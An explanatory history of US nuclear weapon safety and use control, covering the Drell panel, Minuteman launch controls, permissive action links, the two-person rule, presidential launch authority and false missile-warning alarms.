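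Stevens took one side in this dispute, and the Archive cautions that a complete history would need the views of the military commands and the Pentagon. But two official reviews support his account of the delay. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark found that the technical means to improve safety had been available since 1973, and called it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984. In 1988 a Department of Energy group under Gordon Moe concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until the department and the Pentagon resolved the outstanding problems.

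Money was part of the reason. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new ones. Officials expected the new weapons to replace the old, so they left many old ones unchanged. Defense Department policy also called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which allowed a military need to outweigh a safety improvement.

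Waiting for a replacement can make sense for a single weapon, since modifying a bomb just before it retires wastes money. But the plan fails if the replacement is late or the military recalls the old weapon. The military moved the B53, a large strategic bomb, into inactive reserve in 1984 but returned it to active service in 1987. The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy had judged that the B53 and another old model, the B28, might behave unpredictably or undesirably in credible accidents. Technicians hurriedly fitted the B53 with a single strong link, finishing in October 1988. The departments acknowledged that the modified bombs still did not meet modern criteria.

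The short-range attack missile, or SRAM-A, stayed on alert for even longer without improved protection. Bombers carried it with the W69 warhead, and people had raised concerns about its safety since 1974. In their report for 1988, the two departments told the president that it was the only weapon on bomber alert without an improved system to prevent detonation. They planned to replace it with a new missile, the SRAM II, to be delivered between 1993 and 1998. Although they had brought the final delivery forward by one year during 1988, the last of the old warheads would still have left service 24 years after the first warnings.

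Public attention brought quicker action. Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified before Congress, and the Washington Post ran six articles on weapon safety between 23 and 29 May 1990. Ten days after the last article, on 8 June, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert, and by the end of the year he had permanently banned loading it on alert B-52s in peacetime. Publicity was probably not the whole cause, since the end of the Cold War had also made the missile easier to give up, but 16 years of internal warnings had not been enough to get it taken off alert.

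### The Drell panel's investigation

The laboratory directors' testimony on 27 February 1990 also led the House Armed Services Committee to commission an outside review. The committee, chaired by Les Aspin, appointed three physicists: Sidney Drell of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, John Foster of the aerospace company TRW, and Charles Townes of the University of California at Berkeley. The Senate Armed Services Committee joined the request. The panel had to assess how the government checked the safety of its weapons, whether the safety criteria were adequate, and whether existing and planned weapons met them. It delivered its report in December 1990 and put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified chapter.

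The panel noted there had been no damaging accident since 1968 and was impressed by the care military units took. But most weapons in the stockpile would need modification to meet the 1968 criteria unless the military retired them. For some weapons, the government lacked the data for a credible safety analysis.

Drell and colleagues described two accidents in which SRAM-A missiles could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. A bomber carrying the missiles might catch fire while its crew practised starting the engines, or another aircraft might crash into a loaded bomber parked near the runway. The panel thought that taking the missiles off alert and keeping them in reserve was not enough, because the Air Force might load them again in a crisis, under great stress, when accidents would be more likely.

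The panel praised the government for quickly modifying some nuclear artillery shells, which had removed a "serious safety concern". The unclassified report does not identify the defect. Most shells could not use insensitive explosive without a severe penalty, so the Army had tried to protect them from the outside. The U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy reported that the Army used accident-resistant containers when moving shells by helicopter. By August 1988 technicians had also finished fitting steel plates inside the storage containers for one type of shell, so that one exploding shell would not set off its neighbours.

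The Trident II submarine missile was a harder case because it was new. Its W88 warheads contained conventional explosive rather than the insensitive kind, and they stood in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor. The motor's propellant could detonate, so the panel feared an accident during loading. In 1983 officials had judged that insensitive explosive would bring little benefit because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. They also wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with eight warheads.

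According to the panel, the Navy could have made the missile safer by using insensitive explosive and accepting a modest cut in yield, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A propellant that was very difficult, if not impossible, to detonate would have reduced the range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4 per cent.

The panel also expected arms-control treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. A safer missile with fewer warheads might then fly further than the existing one, so the military argument against redesign would be much weaker. Production of the W88 had already stopped because the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores, was shut. The panel asked for an immediate policy review of whether to redesign, weighing the risk against cost, delay and military need.

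### Who should check the designers?

The panel's main complaint about oversight was that many of the people who judged a weapon's safety worked for the organisation that wanted the weapon. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the group that studied its safety, and most of the group's members usually reported to that service. The panel called this a built-in conflict of interest. However, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy had described the same groups in their report for 1988 as strong and as providing independent participation. Both departments and the Defense Nuclear Agency did send members, but a minority of outside members provides much weaker oversight than independent control would.

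Rank caused a similar problem. A one-star admiral chaired a committee created in 1989 to bring safety issues to senior officials, although some of its members were two-star officers. The panel thought he might endanger his career by opposing them, and it wanted the most qualified person in the post, whether civilian or military. It also proposed that the Department of Energy chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, the two departments' senior joint body, on safety matters. The Pentagon held two of the council's three seats.

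The panel proposed that the two departments jointly run a red team for every weapon in the stockpile or under development. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's designs. Sandia would look for technical defects in the complete weapon, and the Defense Nuclear Agency would challenge how units handled it. If a red team and a design team could not agree, the red team could take the dispute directly to senior officials, including the two secretaries if necessary.

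The panel also proposed a joint advisory committee of experienced civilians and retired officers to oversee this work and report to the secretaries of defense and energy. The committee, modeled on Britain's Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee, would cover security and use control as well as safety. The red teams would examine the technical details, and the committee would make sure that a warning like the Fowler letter reached someone with the authority to act.

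### Kidder's objections

Senator Edward Kennedy and other members of Congress were worried about nuclear testing and asked Ray Kidder of Livermore for a second opinion. In July 1990 the president's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had written that recent revelations about safety "underscore the importance of testing", which implied that a test ban could leave the country with unsafe weapons. The Drell panel had not estimated how many nuclear tests its recommendations would require.

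Kidder graded each warhead by its safety features. Warheads with ENDS, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit received an A, and those that lacked only the fire-resistant pit received a B. Warheads with ENDS alone received a C, and the worst, including the W69, received a D. He then excluded weapons due for retirement and short-range weapons likely to be withdrawn from Europe. Of the 11 types that remained, two had an A, six had a B, and three had a C (the Minuteman III warhead and the two Trident warheads). Retirement would therefore remove most of the problem without any redesign.

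Kidder assumed that giving a warhead type insensitive explosive would take six nuclear tests on average, and that adding only a fire-resistant pit would take three. Under the existing retirement schedule, 13 types would lack insensitive explosive in 1995 and another seven would lack only the pit. Bringing all of them up to an A would take (13 × 6) + (7 × 3) = 99 tests. If the government retired the older weapons sooner, three types would lack the explosive and six only the pit, so the total would fall to 36, or to 18 without the pit upgrades. Kidder rounded these totals to 100, 40 and 20, and thought that reusing existing warhead designs could cut the number to ten. He called the figures rough estimates, but Scowcroft's concern can be answered fairly well with them, since they show that a short series of tests could have come before a ban.

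Kidder disagreed with the panel about fire-resistant pits. To fit them, technicians would have to take apart and rebuild large numbers of weapons of five types, and each type would probably need at least one nuclear test. He proposed that in peacetime the military instead stop flying nuclear weapons and keep loaded aircraft away from active runways, refuelling and engine starts.

The two departments' own figures support the ban on flights. In 1988 military aircraft moved about 1,000 weapons with conventional explosive within the United States. Department of Energy studies found that a road accident was about 100 times less likely than an air crash to scatter plutonium. The restrictions on loaded aircraft are a less convincing substitute for a safer weapon, because the Air Force would lift them in a crisis. The panel had made the same point about keeping the SRAM-A in reserve. A fire-resistant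 pit is expensive, but it would still give protection when the restrictions were lifted.

The panel also wanted the laboratories to study warheads that kept the plutonium apart from the explosive until arming. Kidder replied that the laboratories had worked on the idea for at least 15 years without a practical result. Such warheads would be larger, heavier and more complex. In an early version from the 1950s, an electric motor moved the nuclear core into the bomb, and an accident could have started the motor. The idea illustrates the always/never dilemma, because it could greatly reduce the risk of an accidental detonation but would probably make the weapon more likely to fail when its use was properly ordered.

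Kidder thought the panel had been too lenient on the Trident missiles. It had concentrated on the new W88 warhead and largely overlooked the older W76, which was also mounted around a motor that could detonate and was deployed in far greater numbers.

### What changed after the reviews

By July 1991 the Navy had begun loading Trident missiles into submarines before attaching the warheads, so that a motor that exploded during loading would have no warheads around it. Kidder suggested the same order for Minuteman missiles. The change was cheap and needed no nuclear tests, but it did not replace the conventional explosive or the detonable propellant.

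On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, ordered the withdrawal of nuclear artillery shells and cancelled the SRAM II. The SRAM-A and the artillery shells, the weapons that had caused most concern, left service or came off alert mainly because the Cold War was ending.

The Trident warheads stayed in service because the submarine force remained central to American deterrence. Kidder had estimated that a new design for the W76 alone might need six nuclear tests. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and both warheads still use conventional explosive.

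## How are weapons kept from being used without an order?

Strong links and weak links protect a warhead from fires, crashes and stray current. They do not stop an officer who has the right equipment and sends the right signals without authority, because the warhead receives the same signals it would receive in a war. Use control covers all technical and procedural means of preventing unauthorised use, including locks on the weapon, rules that require several people to act together, and checks on who those people are.

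### How Minuteman was first meant to launch

In 1961 the Air Force was preparing to deploy Minuteman, a long-range missile that could sit ready to fire in an unattended underground silo. Pentagon officials were uneasy about its launch controls. John Rubel, a senior research official at the Pentagon, had written to the Air Force about the missile in November 1960, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent memoranda of his own. In July 1961 the Air Force appointed a committee of scientists and officials, mostly from outside the service, under James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation. The committee reported on 27 September.

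*Fletcher Committee* (1961), the declassified U.S. Air Force file on the committee's work, describes the planned launch procedure. A squadron had 50 missiles and five launch centres, each with a crew of two officers, and buried cables connected them all. When an order arrived, one crew would send a launch command to all 50 missiles; no crew could launch fewer. The missiles would launch after a second command from a different centre, either together or in a sequence with delays of up to half an hour. If an attack had destroyed the other centres, a single command would take effect after six hours.

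Any other centre could stop a mistaken launch command by sending an "inhibit" command, which put the missiles on hold but did not cancel the first command. The designers feared that a saboteur might block a real launch by sending inhibit commands, so they let a second launch command start the countdown anyway.

If one crew sent a launch command by mistake and another crew inhibited it, all 50 missiles would be one command away from launching until somebody reset the equipment at each silo. Crews in some launch centres might not know this. A single disturbed crew could then launch the whole squadron, and the committee expected officers in the other centres to be "quite trigger happy" after such an alarm.

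The committee also thought that a missile might launch without a command from its crew. About 1,000 wires ran from each launch centre, and the same cables carried launch commands, status reports and maintenance signals. The committee's engineers estimated that a random electrical signal reaching the last decoder in a silo would probably match its code within a day. A signal had to pass other safeguards before reaching that decoder, and the Air Force had specified extremely small probabilities of an unintended launch. The committee replied that analysts were far more likely than that to have missed the worst way the system could fail, so such small probabilities had "very little meaning".

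Its engineers rated protection against the accidental launch of one missile as unsatisfactory, and against the launch of a whole squadron as marginal. They could not see how to test the system adequately before it entered service, and wrote that the only effective test of its safety would be 600 missiles standing ready across the northern United States.

### What the Fletcher committee asked for

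The committee first considered putting one or more people in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut the power to the missile's igniter. No electrical fault or distant crew could then launch the missile alone. The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, which was developing Minuteman, replied that this would double the missile's operating cost over five years. It also argued that people would relax other precautions if they knew a guard sat beside each missile. The committee found this second argument questionable and thought training could deal with the problem.

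It settled for a cheaper version proposed by the contractor Space Technology Laboratories. A separate "launch enable" system would keep each missile's silo door closed and prevent its engine from igniting until an officer switched the system on from the launch centre. Each centre could enable only its own ten missiles, so two rogue crews could have launched at most 20 missiles instead of 50. For stronger control, the contractor suggested locking the switches behind a code word held by a higher commander.

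The enable system was designed to enable a missile if it stopped receiving a continuous tone from its launch centre. This was the opposite of the 1950s bomber procedure, in which bombers turned back if they heard nothing. The contractor chose this design because one explosion that cut the cables around a launch centre would otherwise have disabled ten missiles. A broken cable in peacetime would also remove the extra protection, although the missile would still need its launch commands.

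The committee also asked for missiles to return automatically to their normal state after a single launch command. It wanted equipment in the silo to destroy its codes if anyone opened it, since one maintenance worker might otherwise learn enough to fire the squadron's missiles. It also wanted permanent "devil's advocate" teams to keep looking for weaknesses. The committee had itself come across a dangerous defect in the bomber alerting system, which it had not been assigned to review.

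The schedule was the main obstacle. The Air Force wanted the first missile ready in July 1962, and a major change could take two years to get through testing. The Ballistic Systems Division was reluctant to make hasty changes, which could introduce new faults. It agreed to monitor the decoder from the second group of missiles onwards and to modify the first group later. It was already working on destroying the codes. The committee thought the Air Force could have included all these safety features two or three years earlier if it had consulted outsiders when designing the system.

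The index to the file lists a November 1961 letter in which Fletcher reviewed the equipment changes. It also lists messages from the Strategic Air Command in December and January about the effect of the "Fletcher Committee Program Change" on its schedule. The Air Force had evidently turned at least some of the recommendations into a formal programme change. The titles suggest that the command was worried about delay, but they don't show whether it opposed the changes.

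Minuteman still had serious weaknesses when it entered service in late 1962. Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, quotes a 1962 crew manual, which warned that one type of alarm meant about half the conditions for launch had been met and "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown. Crews could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, according to Blair, their only remedy was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened.

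### Locks for weapons in allied hands

Many American nuclear weapons in Europe were kept ready on allied aircraft. In 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured bases there. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* reprints a description of what American visitors found. A German or Turkish aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons stood on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry was asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, an American weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

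In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive action links (PALs) for weapons assigned to NATO. Anderson's chapter puts their number at 7,000. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis of October, although the chapter presents it as a response to the crisis. The chapter also reports that officials described the locks to Congress as protection against foreigners, while Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, was more worried about Americans. His concern was that a local commander under heavy attack might decide that Washington would approve of using the bomb if it knew how bad things were.

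A PAL can deal with both dangers because anyone holding the weapon needs a code that somebody else has. American designers came to require three things before a warhead could detonate: authorisation, given by the PAL code; the right physical environment, confirmed by sensors that detect a missile's flight or a shell's acceleration; and clear intent, shown by the crew's arming signal. The PAL was especially important for demolition charges. Soldiers carried these to the target and set a timer, so no sensor could distinguish proper use from theft.

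The first PALs, called Category A, were electromechanical switches that accepted a single four-digit code. Category B also used a four-digit code, but the crew could enter it from the cockpit, so an aircraft could take off with a locked bomb and unlock it once the order arrived. Commanders no longer had to choose between releasing the code early and keeping the aircraft on the ground.

Category D, designed for the Lance battlefield missile, accepted any of six different six-digit codes. In the early 1960s American plans called for massive retaliation, so one signal that unlocked everything might have been enough. Later presidents wanted to be able to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. A weapon that accepts several codes can belong to several groups, and a commander can unlock one group without unlocking the rest. Some older artillery shells and demolition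 charges had only mechanical combination locks.

More codes also made the locks harder to manage. A technician who unlocked a bomb for maintenance might learn its code, so the same code could not protect the whole stockpile. But the president could not send thousands of separate codes in a crisis. The solution was to derive each weapon's code from a master code, using a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, so a technician who learns one weapon's code cannot work out the master code. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, American systems now do this with public-key cryptography, which also protects internet payments.

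PALs spread to most American weapons, but the Navy still did not use them in 1990. British submarines carry what their crews need to arm the missiles.

### How a crew recognises an order

Crews have to check that an order is genuine, because a lock is of little use if an enemy or a prankster can persuade them to open it. In a simplified example from Anderson's chapter, a commander and a subordinate agree that every valid order will be a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Even numbers mean "attack Russia" and odd numbers mean "attack China".

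Only three numbers from 000 to 999 pass the test: 012, 349 and 686. An enemy who knows the method but not the secret remainder has about three chances in 1,000 of guessing a valid number. But if he intercepts the order 012, he can add 337 and get 349, which is also valid and redirects the attack from Russia to China. A real system has to prevent this kind of alteration as well as guessing, and should use each key only once.

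The current Minuteman launch procedure has two stages. Codes from higher authority first enable the missile, a step that an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compared to cocking a pistol. The two crew members then give what the Air Force calls a launch vote. Without the enabling codes, the crew cannot launch, even if both officers want to.

### What the two-person rule assumes

The two-person rule requires that nobody is alone with a nuclear weapon or carries out a critical step alone. In a hypothetical example, if one officer in 1,000 would launch a missile without orders, and the two officers in a crew decide independently, both would do so in only one crew in a million. This is why the rule looks so effective.

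Requiring two officers to launch a weapon protects against unauthorised use mainly if they act independently. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without an order, and officers acted independently, both members of a two-person crew would be willing in about one crew in a million. About two crews in 1,000 would include at least one such officer. If he could persuade, trick or threaten his partner one time in ten, the risk would rise to about one crew in 5,000, which is 200 times as high. Requiring a second launch centre helps because an officer with a pistol can threaten the person beside him but not a crew several miles away. It helps less if both crews are reacting to the same rumour or false message.

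The Fletcher committee was sceptical of the two-person rule because people in similar situations may not act independently. It pointed out that hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in clusters. It thought two people might be enough for a bomber, but wanted more for a system that could launch 50 missiles at once. It also recommended a simple wall between the two officers in a launch centre, so that neither could see or easily coerce the other during a launch.

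The work might affect an officer's judgement. The committee noted that the Air Force was asking professional officers to spend long periods underground at a post where "the well done job is doing nothing". Little was known about how people behaved over time in such conditions. The committee wanted the Air Force to study carefully the best length for duty periods and assignments, and suggested combining a long assignment with something more constructive, such as courses.

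Training makes missile crews more reliable at carrying out a valid order, but it does not prevent an unauthorised launch. According to *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), crews spent two to three months at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and another month or two at their own base before they went on alert. They practised the launch procedure repeatedly in simulators, and an officer who intended to launch without an order would have had the same practice.

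The military also screens the people who work with nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program examines their background, health and conduct before they start, and supervisors continue to watch for problems afterwards. General Robert Kehler, in the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), listed "personnel screening and monitoring" among the main safeguards. Screening depends on a dangerous person giving some warning and on somebody noticing and reporting it. An officer who fears losing his post may hide a problem, and a colleague may not want to end a friend's career over a suspicion.

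The two-person rule has become weaker in the launch centres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, Air Force rules allow one officer at a time to nap on duty if the centre's blast door is closed. The Air Force punished crews at two bases for leaving the door open. The commander responsible for the missiles called this a problem of discipline, not training. While one officer sleeps, the safeguard against the other acting alone is that he lacks a code.

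### Was the Minuteman code eight zeros?

Blair claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlock code for Minuteman to 00000000 because it cared more about a fast launch than about preventing an unauthorised one. According to later press reports, the code stayed at that setting from 1962 to 1977. When the House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation, the Air Force replied that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

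Blair answered by citing the Air Force's own documents. The technical manual in force in June 1973 told crews that eight switches on the launch enable panel would normally be set to 00000000, and included a picture of them. The launch checklist told a crew member to turn a separate switch to "enable", but did not tell him to enter a code first. In the March 1978 manual, the eight switches were normally at another setting, and a new step told the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the enable switch.

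The change came from a plan to save money, according to a 1977 Strategic Air Command history that Blair also quotes. The command wanted fewer missile officers, each on duty more often. It planned to let one of the two officers on a shift sleep, so it had to ensure that the other could not launch a missile alone. It would do this by "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centre and sending the code to the crew in an emergency action message.

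The Air Force's denial may be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the command to the missile. The eight zeros may have been only a setting on the panel, while a different code stored inside the launch centre enabled the missile. If so, an official could truthfully say that the missile never received a code of eight zeros. The published parts of the Air Force's reply do not offer this explanation.

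The distinction makes no difference to preventing unauthorised use, because a lock protects against a crew only if the crew cannot open it on its own. Before 1977 the crew could enable its missiles by turning a switch, whatever digits the equipment then sent. Blair therefore has the better case on the main point, at least for the years that the 1973 manual covers. His evidence for the 1960s is weaker. He says that no earlier manual mentions an unlock code, but the surviving record does not show that officials chose zeros to get round Kennedy's order. That order applied to weapons in NATO commands, so an open lock on missiles in the United States would have gone against its spirit but not its terms.

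Zeros alone were never enough to launch a missile. The procedure still required launch commands, normally from two centres, so an unauthorised launch would usually have needed four officers. Before 1977, protection against such a launch therefore depended almost entirely on people. Burr found that after *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which a deranged general starts a nuclear war, the Air Force made its own film to reassure the public by showing how difficult an unauthorised attack would be. It never used the film publicly.

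### When commanders have authority in advance

A lock could block retaliation if the president is dead or out of contact. One answer is predelegation, in which the president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Declassified papers show that President Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s for attacks in which commanders could not reach him. In 2017 Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate hearing, said that no general, admiral or defence secretary has the authority to order nuclear use. Any arrangements for a president who cannot be reached remain secret.

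Giving a commander advance authority to use nuclear weapons weakens the locks on them, because a commander who may have to act alone needs the code. The locks still protect against a thief or a junior officer, but not against the commander. Advance authority also makes it harder to tell whether he has acted without authorisation. If he is allowed to fire when communications fail during an attack, he has to decide for himself whether an attack is under way and whether silence from Washington means that the government has been destroyed, and he could be sincerely wrong about both.

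A compromise is to divide the code among several people. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a backup system, activated in times of tension, in which certain combinations of officials or commanders could unlock weapons. The mathematics behind it is called secret sharing. In a simple case, suppose the code is 40. A planner draws a straight line that starts at a height of 40 and rises by 3 at each step, and gives one officer the height after one step (43), another the height after two steps (46) and a third the height after three (49). Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 40. One officer alone cannot, because lines of every slope pass through his point.

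With real codes the numbers are much larger, but the effect is the same. The system still works if one officer is lost, and no single officer has control. It has the same weakness as the two-person rule, because one false report could deceive all the officers.

### Should one person be able to order nuclear use?

None of these safeguards restrains the president, who can decide alone to use the whole arsenal and whose valid order releases the codes. In 2017, after President Trump's threats to North Korea alarmed many voters, Congress held its first foreign relations committee hearing on this authority since 1976.

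Supporters of sole authority argue first that time is short. Corker said that an incoming missile attack leaves no time for debate. Requiring a second signature would also give an enemy another person to kill or cut off. If each of two officials had a 90 per cent chance of being reachable after an attack, independently of the other, an order that needed both could go ahead only 81 per cent of the time. Allowing any one of three officials to give the second approval would raise the figure to almost 90 per cent. But one attack on Washington might kill all three, and finding one of them would still take some of the few minutes available.

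Another argument against giving a general a veto is that it would weaken civilian control. President Truman insisted that the atomic bomb was not an ordinary military weapon and kept the decision to use it away from the armed forces, a choice that a general's veto would partly reverse. Giving the veto to a cabinet member would keep it in civilian hands, but Peter Feaver told the hearing that such proposals raise constitutional questions about taking power from the president. Kehler warned that changes or conflicting signals could also affect the confidence of people serving in the nuclear forces, as well as deterrence, including the deterrence that protects allies.

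Senator Benjamin Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the system was designed to respond to a massive Soviet attack, which is no longer the most likely danger. A nuclear war might now grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea. In such a conflict, the president would not have to fire quickly to save the American arsenal and might have time to consult Congress. Cardin said he could not assure his constituents that the system would prevent "an impulsive and irrational decision" to use nuclear weapons.

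Kehler said that the armed forces do not follow orders blindly. A nuclear order must comply with the law of war, including the rules that force must be necessary and proportionate and must distinguish military targets from civilians. As head of Strategic Command, he shared the duty to raise legal concerns before an attack went ahead. This safeguard protects against a plainly illegal order, especially one given outside a crisis, but much less against an unwise order that is arguably lawful. Kehler also said that crews must have "complete confidence" that others have already applied the legal standards, so a refusal would have to come from a few senior people, probably within minutes.

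Advisers may also push the president towards an attack. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said that planners had built a system that drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair (2014) quotes him to support the view that a president would have needed more will to hold back than to fire. The final decision belonged to the president alone, but if Butler was right, unelected planners had already done much to shape it.

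The most practical reform would require a second person's agreement only if the United States were to use nuclear weapons first. The president could still respond alone to a nuclear attack, so the objection that there is no time to get a second person's agreement would mostly disappear. The main drawback would be for allies, some of whom rely on the threat that America might use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion. The second person should be someone the president cannot easily dismiss, for the same reason that the officers in a launch crew should not be able to coerce each other.

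But this reform would do little to prevent mistaken use. A president who believed a false warning would think the enemy had already fired, and would order what he took to be retaliation. He and his advisers would think the rule for first use did not apply, even though the American missiles would be the first to launch.

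## Why have warning systems reported attacks that were not happening?

Nuclear weapons are most likely to be used by mistake in response to a false report that enemy missiles are already on their way. Such reports have arisen in two ways. Sometimes a sensor detected a real object, such as the Moon or a research rocket, that looked like a missile. At other times the sensors detected nothing, but a computer elsewhere in the warning system displayed an attack that was not happening.

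### From a detection to the president

Computers compared the heat detected by American warning satellites with the heat recorded from earlier Soviet launches. But other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A less sensitive system would produce fewer false detections, but it might miss a real launch. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated two false alarms in June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee, called this balance a continuing problem in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

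Officers dealt with doubtful detections in up to three steps. In a missile display conference, duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon centre and its alternate in Maryland compared their data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted them:

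| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore met to consider a possible threat about every five days in 1979, and more than twice a week in early 1980.

A false alarm is most dangerous under launch on warning, because the president has to act on sensor data alone and nobody can recall a missile. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US arms control agency, calculated that sending a Minuteman launch order took four minutes and that crews needed another 11 to decode it, verify it and start the launch. Including the delay before the first warning, a missile could leave its silo about 18 minutes after a Soviet attack began and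 be safely clear after about 21. Soviet land-based missiles would arrive after about 30, which left roughly nine minutes to reach the president and for him to decide. According to the study, it could take hours in a surprise attack to assemble the leadership and establish who was in charge.

McDonnell Douglas nevertheless thought the danger of a false alarm was exaggerated. It called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measured different things "infinitesimal". It also argued that a serious attack would hit bomber bases and command centres in the first minutes, so nuclear explosions in the United States would confirm the warning before any Minuteman missile was launched. That argument depends on a slow launch, but the same study looked at ways to cut the launch time to 11 minutes or less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Bruce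 Blair believed that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack weakened once planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s.

### How much should one alarm count?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a second sensor adds. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real:

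(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If two independent sensors with these error rates both raise the alarm, the odds rise from about 1 in 100,000 to nearly 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

Now suppose that both sensors send their data through one computer, and that some of the false alarms start in that computer and appear on both channels at once. Most of the benefit disappears even if such faults are rare:

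| Share of each sensor's false alarms that start in the shared computer | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Half | 2% |

So McDonnell Douglas was right about two truly independent systems, but it is easy to lose that independence between the sensor and the screen.

A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. If one sensor raises the alarm but an independent, working sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers used this kind of reasoning in most of the cases below.

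The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. A single alarm from the same sensor alone would then raise that estimate to 91 per cent.

### Real objects that looked like missiles

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest level of alert before officers realised that the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. If the equipment matches the echo to one of these later pulses, the Moon appears much closer than it is. In the usual account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon,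 asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on America unlikely.

A radar in Oregon caused a smaller alarm on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

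Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to an old rocket body falling out of orbit, but the cause may be less certain. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look less probable, and that the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile.

Real missiles set off the warning on the night of 14 March 1980. The Soviet Union had fired four from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the possible path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes.

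The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a much more dangerous time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet intelligence, military and political figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September that year, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

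Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust the satellite system, which was new. The lack of radar confirmation was the best of these reasons, although the radars could not yet have detected missiles that had only just left the United States. The small number of missiles was weaker evidence, because an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

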